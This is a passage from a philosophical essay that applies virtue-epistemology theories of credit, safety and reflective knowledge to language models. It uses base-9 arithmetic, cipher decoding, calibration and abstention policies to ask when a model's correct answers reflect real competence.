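(⅓ × 0.1) ÷ (⅓ × 0.1 + ⅓ × 0.9 + ⅓ × 0.9) = 0.1 ÷ 1.9 ≈ 0.05.

The other two explanations, a narrow skill and stored answers, now each have a probability of 0.9 ÷ 1.9 ≈ 0.47. The failure makes a general procedure very unlikely, but it doesn't favor either of these two over the other, because failure was equally likely under both.

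Credit depends mainly on whether the model has *some* real procedure for adding in base 10. The probability that it does was 0.67 before the test and is now 0.05 + 0.47, or about 0.53. This drop helps the critic much less than the sharp fall in the probability of a general procedure suggests.

The exact numbers matter less than the fact that a narrow skill and stored answers predict the failure equally well. If we thought the instruction so confusing that even a model with a general procedure would fail half the time, the probabilities after the failure would be 0.22 for the general procedure and 0.39 for each of the other two. To separate those two, we need a test on which they predict different results.

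Unusual instances under unchanged rules provide such a test. A model with a real procedure for base 10 should be able to add most pairs of four-digit numbers, while a model with stored answers will usually fail because it has stored few of these sums. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the probability of success on four-digit sums is 0.9 with either procedure and 0.05 with stored answers. The table shows how the probability of each explanation would change if the model took this test after failing in base 9, assuming that the two results are independent given each explanation.

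| Explanation | At the start | After failure in base 9 | If it then adds long numbers well | If it then adds them badly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General procedure | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Procedure only for base 10 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| Stored answers | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

If the model adds long numbers well, the probability that it has a real procedure for base 10 rises to about 0.95, higher than before it failed in base 9, but if it adds them badly, the probability falls to about 0.10. The result on long sums therefore matters far more for credit than the result in base 9. GPT-4 got 83.4 percent of four-digit sums right in base 10, so it looks closer to the first case.

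Chase and Simon's experiment included a similar test, though for another purpose. They showed the master nine new positions from master games, and he recognised four of them within a second. If he had relied on memories of whole games, he should have done much better on those four. Yet he placed 83 percent of the pieces correctly in the positions he recognised and 79 percent in the others. His skill was limited to realistic positions but didn't depend on having seen the particular position before, much as a language model might have a real procedure that works only in base 10.

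GPT-4's results on ciphers and reversed lists are less favourable. Its scores fell sharply, though not to zero, when the right answer was an unlikely piece of text, even though the rules were the same. A model may apply a procedure imperfectly and also favour likely text. If so, "real procedure or stored answers" is a false choice, and the model may deserve partial credit.

### How much credit a helped success deserves

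GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of likely sentences and 13 percent of very unlikely ones with a shift of 13. Suppose that the 13 percent is what it could decode without any help from likely text, and that this help simply adds to its score. Then 51 − 13 = 38 points of its score on likely sentences came from the help, and

38 ÷ 51 ≈ 75 percent

of its successes on likely sentences depended on it. The same calculation gives about 45 percent for reversing lists, where its scores were 97 and 53 percent, and about 98 percent for swapping articles with the word before them, where its scores were 83 and 2 percent.

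These are rough estimates. Very unlikely sentences may be harder in other ways, perhaps because a model breaks them into less familiar tokens, and they may still provide some help because their individual words are real. The calculation also doesn't identify which answers needed help. If GPT-4 decoded a particular likely sentence correctly, we can say only that it had about a one in four chance of succeeding without the help.

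It also doesn't follow that three quarters of the credit belongs to the model's expectations. Expectations alone would almost never have produced "Are they now building a bridge of their own?", because countless other sentences are also likely, so GPT-4 needed the coded letters to have any chance of finding this one. If the letters alone would yield 13 percent and expectations alone almost nothing, then the other 38 points came from using both together. Those points can't be divided between the two, just as a rectangle's area can't be divided between its width and its height.

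Sosa allows partial credit, since he gives Morris some for a belief Morris owes mostly to a stranger. Kvanvig thinks this makes credit too easy to earn. If a young child earns enough credit for what adults tell her, even though most of the explanation lies outside her, then the driver who happened to look at the only real barn should earn enough too. Sosa accepts this result, but Greco would not. The cipher raises a slightly different problem. GPT-4's expectations are stored in its own weights, so the credit for using them doesn't go to anyone else, except in the general sense that people wrote the training text. We have to decide which of the model's abilities gets the credit, and whether using expectations counts as a competence at all.

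Readers constantly use expectations. If a word in a letter is smudged, a good reader can often work it out from the rest of the sentence. She may also read straight past a misspelling. We count relying on expectations as part of reading well, because it usually gives the right result and lets her read quickly. Experts rely on expectations too. *Optimal forgetting* traces skilled chess players' advantage in recalling positions to statistical regularities in real games, and we don't consider their recall any less their own for that reason.

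By Sosa's standards, then, using expectations can be a competence, because it has a basis in the performer, can be reliable in ordinary conditions, and is something people value. If a user wants to read an ordinary message that has been enciphered, a model that combines the letters with its knowledge of English does what she wants. It would deserve credit for decoding *ordinary messages* if it did so reliably, which GPT-4 didn't.

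The comparison with reading is limited, however, because part of a smudged word is missing and has to be inferred, while a coded message with a known shift contains everything needed to decode it. When a model uses expectations to decode such a message, it makes up for its own imprecision in shifting letters. People also rely on expectations when they skim, but a proofreader has to stop doing so to see what is on the page rather than what probably should be there.

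Whether expectations help therefore depends on what the message is for. If someone encodes a password made of random letters, a model that decodes it as the nearest English word has failed, even if the same tendency helped it decode a news report.

Reversing a list is a harder case for the defender than reading a cipher. People reverse lists of names or numbers as readily as lists of words that make a sentence, so a competence limited to sensible sentences would be of little use to them. GPT-4 was reliable on such sentences, with 97 percent accuracy, and its method deserves some credit. But if nearly half of those successes depended on the answer being likely, we shouldn't give all the credit to a competence at reversing lists.

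## Nearby error, luck and awareness of one's own limits

A model can add 27 and 15 by a sound method and still come close to a mistake, because it would have answered a slightly different question wrongly. Epistemologists disagree about whether such nearby errors detract from a success. Their usual example is a driver who happens to look at the only real barn in an area full of fake ones.

Kvanvig credits Carl Ginet with inventing the case and Alvin Goldman with making it famous in 1976. Almost anywhere else nearby, the driver would have mistaken a façade for a barn. His luck differs from Mary's when she mistook her brother-in-law for her husband. Mary was looking at the wrong man, so her belief was true only by luck. The driver correctly sees a real barn and is lucky only in where he stopped, which Duncan Pritchard calls *environmental luck*.

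Most epistemologists deny that the driver knows he is looking at a barn, but other people tend to disagree. Carter, in *Stratified Virtue Epistemology* (2023), cites several experiments in which participants leaned towards saying that he knows, including one by John Turri in which 80 percent said so.

### Whether the driver knows

Sosa agrees with the majority in Turri's experiment, because he counts the driver's belief as apt. The driver was in fact well placed, even though he could easily have been badly placed.

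John Greco denies that the belief is apt. He treats abilities as relative to environments, so he thinks the driver lacks the ability to recognise barns in this district.

Carter objects that this would take away too many abilities. Suppose an archer picks one of several targets and hits it, unaware that invisible force fields around all the others would have repelled his arrow. The shot seems just as skilful as it would on an ordinary range. But if nearby failures remove the driver's ability to recognise barns, they should also remove the archer's ability to hit targets. Greco could accept this, but he would then have to explain why the shot seems so clearly skilful.

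Pritchard agrees with Sosa that the driver's success is due to his ability, but denies that the driver knows. In Pritchard's view, knowledge also requires *safety*, which the driver's belief lacks. A belief is safe if the person would still have been right in most of the nearby ways things could have gone, when forming the belief in the same way.

Safety isn't enough for knowledge either, which is why Pritchard keeps a condition about ability. In one of his examples, a man reads the temperature from a broken thermometer while someone hidden in the room adjusts the heating to match each reading. The man can't easily go wrong, but his abilities explain almost none of his success. Similarly, if a user secretly rewrote each sum to fit a model's answer, the model would always be right without adding.

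Pino (2025), in *Competencia, Seguridad y Situación en el Fiabilismo de Virtudes*, argues that Pritchard's extra condition is unnecessary because Sosa's situation condition already contains safety. He imagines three equally good basketball players who each score from the three-point line. Anna shoots under lights that are in no danger of failing. Bonny shoots while an electrical fault threatens to black out the stadium. Cindy shoots just as the lights go out. Pino thinks that Cindy was lucky and that Anna and Bonny both scored through competence, since Bonny had the light she needed. He says that the driver also succeeded through competence, although in a later sentence he seems to credit his account with explaining why the driver does *not* know.

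The example supports giving Bonny credit, but it doesn't show that the situation condition guarantees Pritchard's kind of safety, because Bonny could easily have been in Cindy's position. In Carter's more exact statement, the condition guarantees only that the performer would not easily have failed *while her skill, shape and situation stayed as they were*. Pritchard can reply that his worry was precisely that the situation could easily have changed.

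Sosa settles for the weaker guarantee because Pritchard's kind of safety would rule out too much ordinary knowledge. Someone who sees a fire could easily have dozed off and dreamed of one. If nearby dreams made her waking belief unsafe, she wouldn't know there was a fire even when wide awake and looking at it. A defender of safety can answer that people form beliefs differently in dreams, so those errors don't count. Carter thinks this answer assumes something a sceptic would dispute. A model's shape can be just as fragile. If a server chose the temperature at random before each question, a correct answer given at a low temperature could still be apt on Sosa's view, even though a high temperature had been just as likely.

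### What counts as close for a language model

To apply safety to arithmetic, we have to ask whether the same way of answering could easily have produced a different belief that was false. If we asked only whether the belief itself could have been false, a lucky guess that 27 + 15 is 42 in base 10 would count as safe, because it is necessarily true.

For a language model, the nearest error may be a different answer to the same question. A model that gives 42 a probability of 0.9 will answer something else one time in ten. Testers can measure how often this happens by asking the question repeatedly, whereas nobody can repeat the driver's glance.

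It is harder to say how close an error on a different question is, because similar wording doesn't make a question likely to be asked. "What is 27 + 15 in base 9?" differs from the base-10 question by a single number, so an error on it is very close if closeness is measured by wording, even if nobody is likely to ask it. In the same way, a façade ten metres from the real barn poses no threat to the driver if it stands behind a wall where he will never see it.

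Closeness could instead depend on which questions the model is likely to receive. This fits much better with the idea of what could *easily* have happened. Safety would then depend on the users as well as the model, so two copies of the same weights could differ in what they know. This view also leaves open how far ahead to look, since a user who has asked only base-10 sums for a year may start a course on number systems tomorrow.

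Similar wording is still useful for testing whether the stated base affects a model's answer. If the model gives the same answer to both versions of the question, the base had no effect, whether or not anyone would normally ask for that base.

### One user and a mixed stream

Suppose a model has a real procedure for adding in base 10 and always uses it. One user, a shopkeeper, asks it only base-10 sums. Another sends a stream of sums without stating the base, and means half of them to be in base 9. All the numerals use only the digits 0 to 8, and every base-9 sum needs a carry, so its answer differs from the base-10 answer. The model gets half the stream wrong. It then receives 27 + 15, which the sender happens to mean in base 10, and answers 42.

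The stream closely resembles the barn district because the base-9 sums look exactly like base-10 sums. Assuming the model's answers are enough like beliefs, each theory should treat the answer 42 as follows.

| Theory | Shopkeeper | Mixed stream: credit for 42 | Mixed stream: knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sosa | Credit and knowledge | Yes | Yes, of the basic grade |
| Greco | Credit and knowledge | No | No |
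| Pritchard | Credit and knowledge | Yes | No |
| Pino | Credit and knowledge | Yes | Yes |

The theories agree about the shopkeeper if she would only ever ask questions in base 10. In that case, the model's failures in base 9 don't make its answers to her unsafe.

They differ about the stream, though Pritchard disagrees with Sosa about knowledge, not credit. Pritchard's verdict also depends on what share of the sums are in base 9. If only one in a hundred were, the model would be right in most nearby cases, and its answers might well count as safe. Greco's verdict should shift in the same way, because an ability that is unreliable in one stream may be reliable in another.

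Carter explains Sosa's generous verdict by saying that the proper situation for recognising a barn includes being in front of one. But someone who called everything a barn would also be right whenever she was in front of one. Competence at recognising barns must therefore include telling them apart from ordinary trees and cows, even if it doesn't include detecting clever façades. Similarly, the model in the mixed stream deserves credit for adding 27 and 15 correctly, but not for identifying the base, since it would have assumed base 10 anyway.

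Pino's objection to Greco's approach also applies here. If abilities are specific to environments, Cindy lacks an ability to score in the dark, and we seem to need a new ability for every kind of stadium. A model would likewise need one ability for adding in streams without base 9 and another for streams with a little base 9. It seems simpler to say that the model has one ability and that some streams are bad places to rely on it.

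GPT-4's failures in base 9 do not fit the comparison with disguised barns very well, because Wu and colleagues always stated the base, which is like putting a sign on every façade. A driver who ignores such signs has not been deceived, and the comprehension check had shown that GPT-4 could usually understand the stated base.

### Knowing that one's belief is apt

The driver would do better if he had heard about the façades and walked around each barn before deciding. Sosa describes this improvement in terms of a second level of competence, the performer's ability to judge her own chances of success.

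In 2007 Sosa defined *reflective* knowledge, the grade above animal knowledge, as apt belief that one aptly believes to be apt. If K stands for animal knowledge and K⁺ for reflective knowledge, then

K⁺(p) ↔ K(K(p)).

This let Sosa explain why so many philosophers deny that the driver knows. The driver has animal knowledge, but these philosophers have noticed that he lacks reflective knowledge. Sosa used a similar example in which someone sees a red surface in normal light, but a joker controls the lighting and could just as easily have shown her a white surface under red light. She knows that the surface is red. On the 2007 view, however, she can't competently take it for granted that the light is normal, because the joker could too easily have changed it.

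Kvanvig thinks this is inconsistent. Sosa counts the belief that the surface is red as apt even though it could easily have been false. The belief that one *knows* it is red could easily have been false for the same reason, so Kvanvig asks why that should matter only at the second level. He also points out that animals and small children have plenty of knowledge without the concepts needed to assume anything about normal conditions.

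Sosa later changed his mind about the driver. According to *Sosa's Epistemology in Perspective*, in *Epistemic Explanations* (2021) he grants reflective knowledge to people in barn cases even though their beliefs are unsafe. He also introduces a higher grade in that book, *secure* knowledge full well. Brogaard, in *Virtue Epistemology and Epistemic Responsibility* (2023), explains that safety becomes a requirement only at this grade. The person must not be in a position where she could too easily have kept judging her belief apt without being competent. The driver fails this test because he would have been just as confident in front of a façade.

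Brogaard thinks the higher grades are better because more of the success is creditable to the person. If so, credit comes in degrees. The model in the mixed stream would earn some credit for answering 42, but less than a model that noticed something odd about the stream and asked which base the sender meant.

### Answering because one is likely to be right

Competent performers also choose which attempts to make. Brogaard gives Sosa's example of looking at a car at dusk. There may be little risk in judging that it is a car but too much in judging that it is black, since dark blue cars look black in poor light. The sensible viewer judges that it is a car and suspends judgement on whether it is black.

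Sosa calls a performance *fully apt* if the performer's competent assessment of her chances guides her to an apt success. Carter illustrates this with a basketball player who is barely within his reliable shooting range but doesn't know it. He shoots and scores through skill. Later he learns from a recording that the shot was apt. This may help him answer someone who thinks he was lucky, but it doesn't improve the shot. For that, he needed to assess the distance before shooting, and to shoot because of that assessment.

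Carter argues from this that Sosa's term "reflective knowledge" covers two things. One is knowing that a belief one already holds is apt, which helps to defend it. The other is knowing that a belief *would* be apt if one formed it, which helps in deciding whether to form it. The distinction also applies to language models. If a model answers 42 and then adds that it is confident, the added statement may be accurate about the answer, but it comes too late to affect whether the model answers.

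Carter also changes Sosa's account of what connects the two levels. A player who correctly judged that he was in range, and then tossed a coin to decide whether to shoot, would get no benefit from the judgement. Sosa says the assessment must "guide" the performance but doesn't explain what guiding involves. Carter replaces guiding with *basing*, which requires the performer to act for the reason that she would succeed aptly. She can act for this reason because she already aims to answer if, and only if, her answer would be apt.

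Language models may not have that aim. Since 2015 Sosa has distinguished *functional* beliefs from *judgements*. Functional beliefs aim at truth much as a crouching cat's alertness aims at detecting prey, while in a judgement a person intentionally aims at getting the answer right through competence. A model could have something like functional beliefs without intentions. If it has no intentions, it can't make fully apt judgements in Sosa's sense, however well it monitors its own reliability. We can still ask whether it monitors its reliability, just as we can credit a bridge without supposing that it has reasons.

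### What a performer may take for granted

Nobody can check everything before acting. In one of Carter's examples, a basketball player takes a free throw while a beaver outside chews on the cable that powers the lights. The player doesn't think about the cable, and that doesn't make his shot any worse. But he would be at fault if he ignored how tired he was.

In his 2021 theory, Sosa separates the two with the notion of *background conditions*, which must hold for the performer's seat, shape and situation to be in place. For example, good light requires a working power supply, so the player may assume that the power supply works.

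Carter finds that what a player may ignore under this rule overlaps with what he should monitor. Normal air pressure is a background condition, because nobody can be in good shape without breathable air. But a drop in pressure can stiffen a player's joints, and players are supposed to monitor their shape. The theory therefore seems to imply that the player should both ignore the pressure and watch for its effects.

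Carter's replacement is based on the rules that sustain a practice. A rule has *reproduction value* if the benefits of following it explain why people keep following it. Basketball players keep monitoring their tiredness because it helps them play well, but a rule of gripping the ball in case the lights fail would make them play worse. Carter proposes that a performer may ignore a risk unless she could easily reduce it by following a rule with reproduction value. He calls the risks she may ignore *de minimis*, a legal term for trifles.

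What counts as a trifle therefore varies with the practice. A fire officer who judges that faulty wiring caused a fire should look for disguised signs of arson, but a homeowner who accepts the officer's judgment doesn't have to.

On this view, a model that adds prices for a shopkeeper may assume they are in base 10. The possibility that they are in base 9 is remote enough to ignore, and checking every price would waste time, so nobody in a shop would keep doing it. A model that helps programmers should be more careful, because programmers often switch bases and benefit from checking. When a user states that the numbers are in base 9, hardly any setting would excuse a model for ignoring it, since almost every practice of answering questions requires reading them.

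### Confidence that falls outside the reliable range

If a model has this second competence, it should be less confident where it is less reliable. Researchers call a model *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 80 percent of the time when it is 80 percent confident.

A model can be well calibrated on average and still be badly overconfident on unfamiliar questions. If 99 percent of its sums were in base 10 and the rest in base 9, GPT-4 would get about 97.6 percent right. If it reported 97.6 percent confidence every time, it would be perfectly calibrated over the whole set. But it scored only 38.6 percent in base 9, so it would overstate its chances there by 59 percentage points, and the user would have no warning. A useful test therefore has to measure calibration separately for familiar and unfamiliar questions.

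Even a model whose confidence falls to 39 percent whenever a prompt contains the words "base 9" has only a crude grasp of its limits. A model with a finer grasp would be more confident about sums like 23 + 14, which has the same answer in both bases, than about sums that need a carry. A model's awareness of its weakness could count as knowledge even if it came from text that people wrote. In one of Carter's cases, a birdwatcher learns from an eye doctor and a statistician how far away he can reliably identify birds, and this counts as knowledge of his own limits.

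Testers also have to choose whether to measure confidence by asking the model to state a number or by using the probability it assigns to its answer. The probability can mislead, because a model that is certain of the answer might divide its probability between "42" and "forty-two", leaving each with a lower probability than the answer they share. A stated number avoids that problem but may have no connection with how the model chose its answer.

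### When to withhold an answer

Withheld answers, or *abstentions*, provide more direct evidence that an assessment affects what a model does. To tell whether a model abstains at the right times, testers need to say how bad a wrong answer is. Suppose that a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer loses c points, and an abstention scores 0. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

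p − c(1 − p).

This is above zero only if p is greater than c ÷ (1 + c). Taking GPT-4's accuracy with chain of thought as its chance of success, the best policy for sums in three bases would be:

| Points lost for a wrong answer | Chance of success needed | Base 10 (98.2%) | Base 11 (56.5%) | Base 9 (38.6%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Above 0% | Answer | Answer | Answer |
| 1 | Above 50% | Answer | Answer | Withhold |
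| 4 | Above 80% | Answer | Withhold | Withhold |

These policies are best for a model whose only information about its reliability is its average accuracy in each base. A model that could identify which of its base-9 answers were likely to be right would give those and withhold the rest. Refusing every base-9 sum would prevent mistakes there, but it would also lose the 38.6 percent that the model could have got right.

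Testers can look for Carter's basing relation by changing the penalty for errors. If the model starts withholding answers to sums in base 11 but still answers those in base 10 when the penalty rises from 1 point to 4, its decision probably depends on something that tracks its chances of being right. If it answers everything regardless of the penalty, or becomes equally cautious about all sums, its stated confidence is more like the judgement of the player who tosses a coin.

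The first row of the table also explains why ordinary tests reveal little about this competence: a model should always guess when wrong answers carry no penalty. The main experiments on changed rules, ciphers and chess scored the models' answers, not whether they abstained when they should have. Their results can show that a model was unreliable in base 9 or in random chess positions, but not whether it could have warned a user. A model trained mostly with rewards for correct final answers may also have had little incentive to learn to abstain.

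A few individual answers give hints about the models' awareness of their own limits. GPT-4 decoded a sentence about a professor as a line from *Hamlet*, which a decoder with a good grasp of her limits would have withheld. QwQ-32B had nearly the opposite problem with nonsense messages, often running out of tokens without either giving an answer or saying that it couldn't.

### Why longer answers prove little

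o1-preview and GPT-5 both wrote more reasoning when cases were unusual, but this does not by itself show that they recognised the cases as hard, because a task can take more steps without being recognised as difficult. A simple program that adds column by column takes longer over ten-digit numbers than over two-digit ones, but it has no estimate of its chances of being right.

Extra length can also come from confusion. A model writes more when it loses track of a chess position and starts again, but it also writes more when it finds a mistake and corrects it, so the number of tokens doesn't distinguish the two cases.

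A debate about people suggests the same caution. The philosopher Hilary Kornblith objects to Sosa's higher grades of knowledge, arguing that reflection often fails to make people more reliable. He says people are bad at identifying what caused their beliefs and often just rationalise when they reflect. For example, the colours of a politician's campaign materials can influence how trustworthy people find the politician without their realising it. Carter replies that some studies find benefits from reflection, and that the objection doesn't apply to reflective knowledge anyway, because such knowledge requires a *competent assessment* of one's belief rather than just more time spent thinking about it.

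To use length as evidence, a tester would have to compare problems that need the same number of steps but differ in how often the model gets them wrong. She could, for example, match base-9 and base-10 sums by their number of digits and carries. If the model wrote more about the base-9 sums, and in particular rechecked the columns where it tended to make mistakes, that would be some evidence that it was monitoring its own reliability. The evidence would be much stronger if the model also withheld its answer when the checks disagreed.
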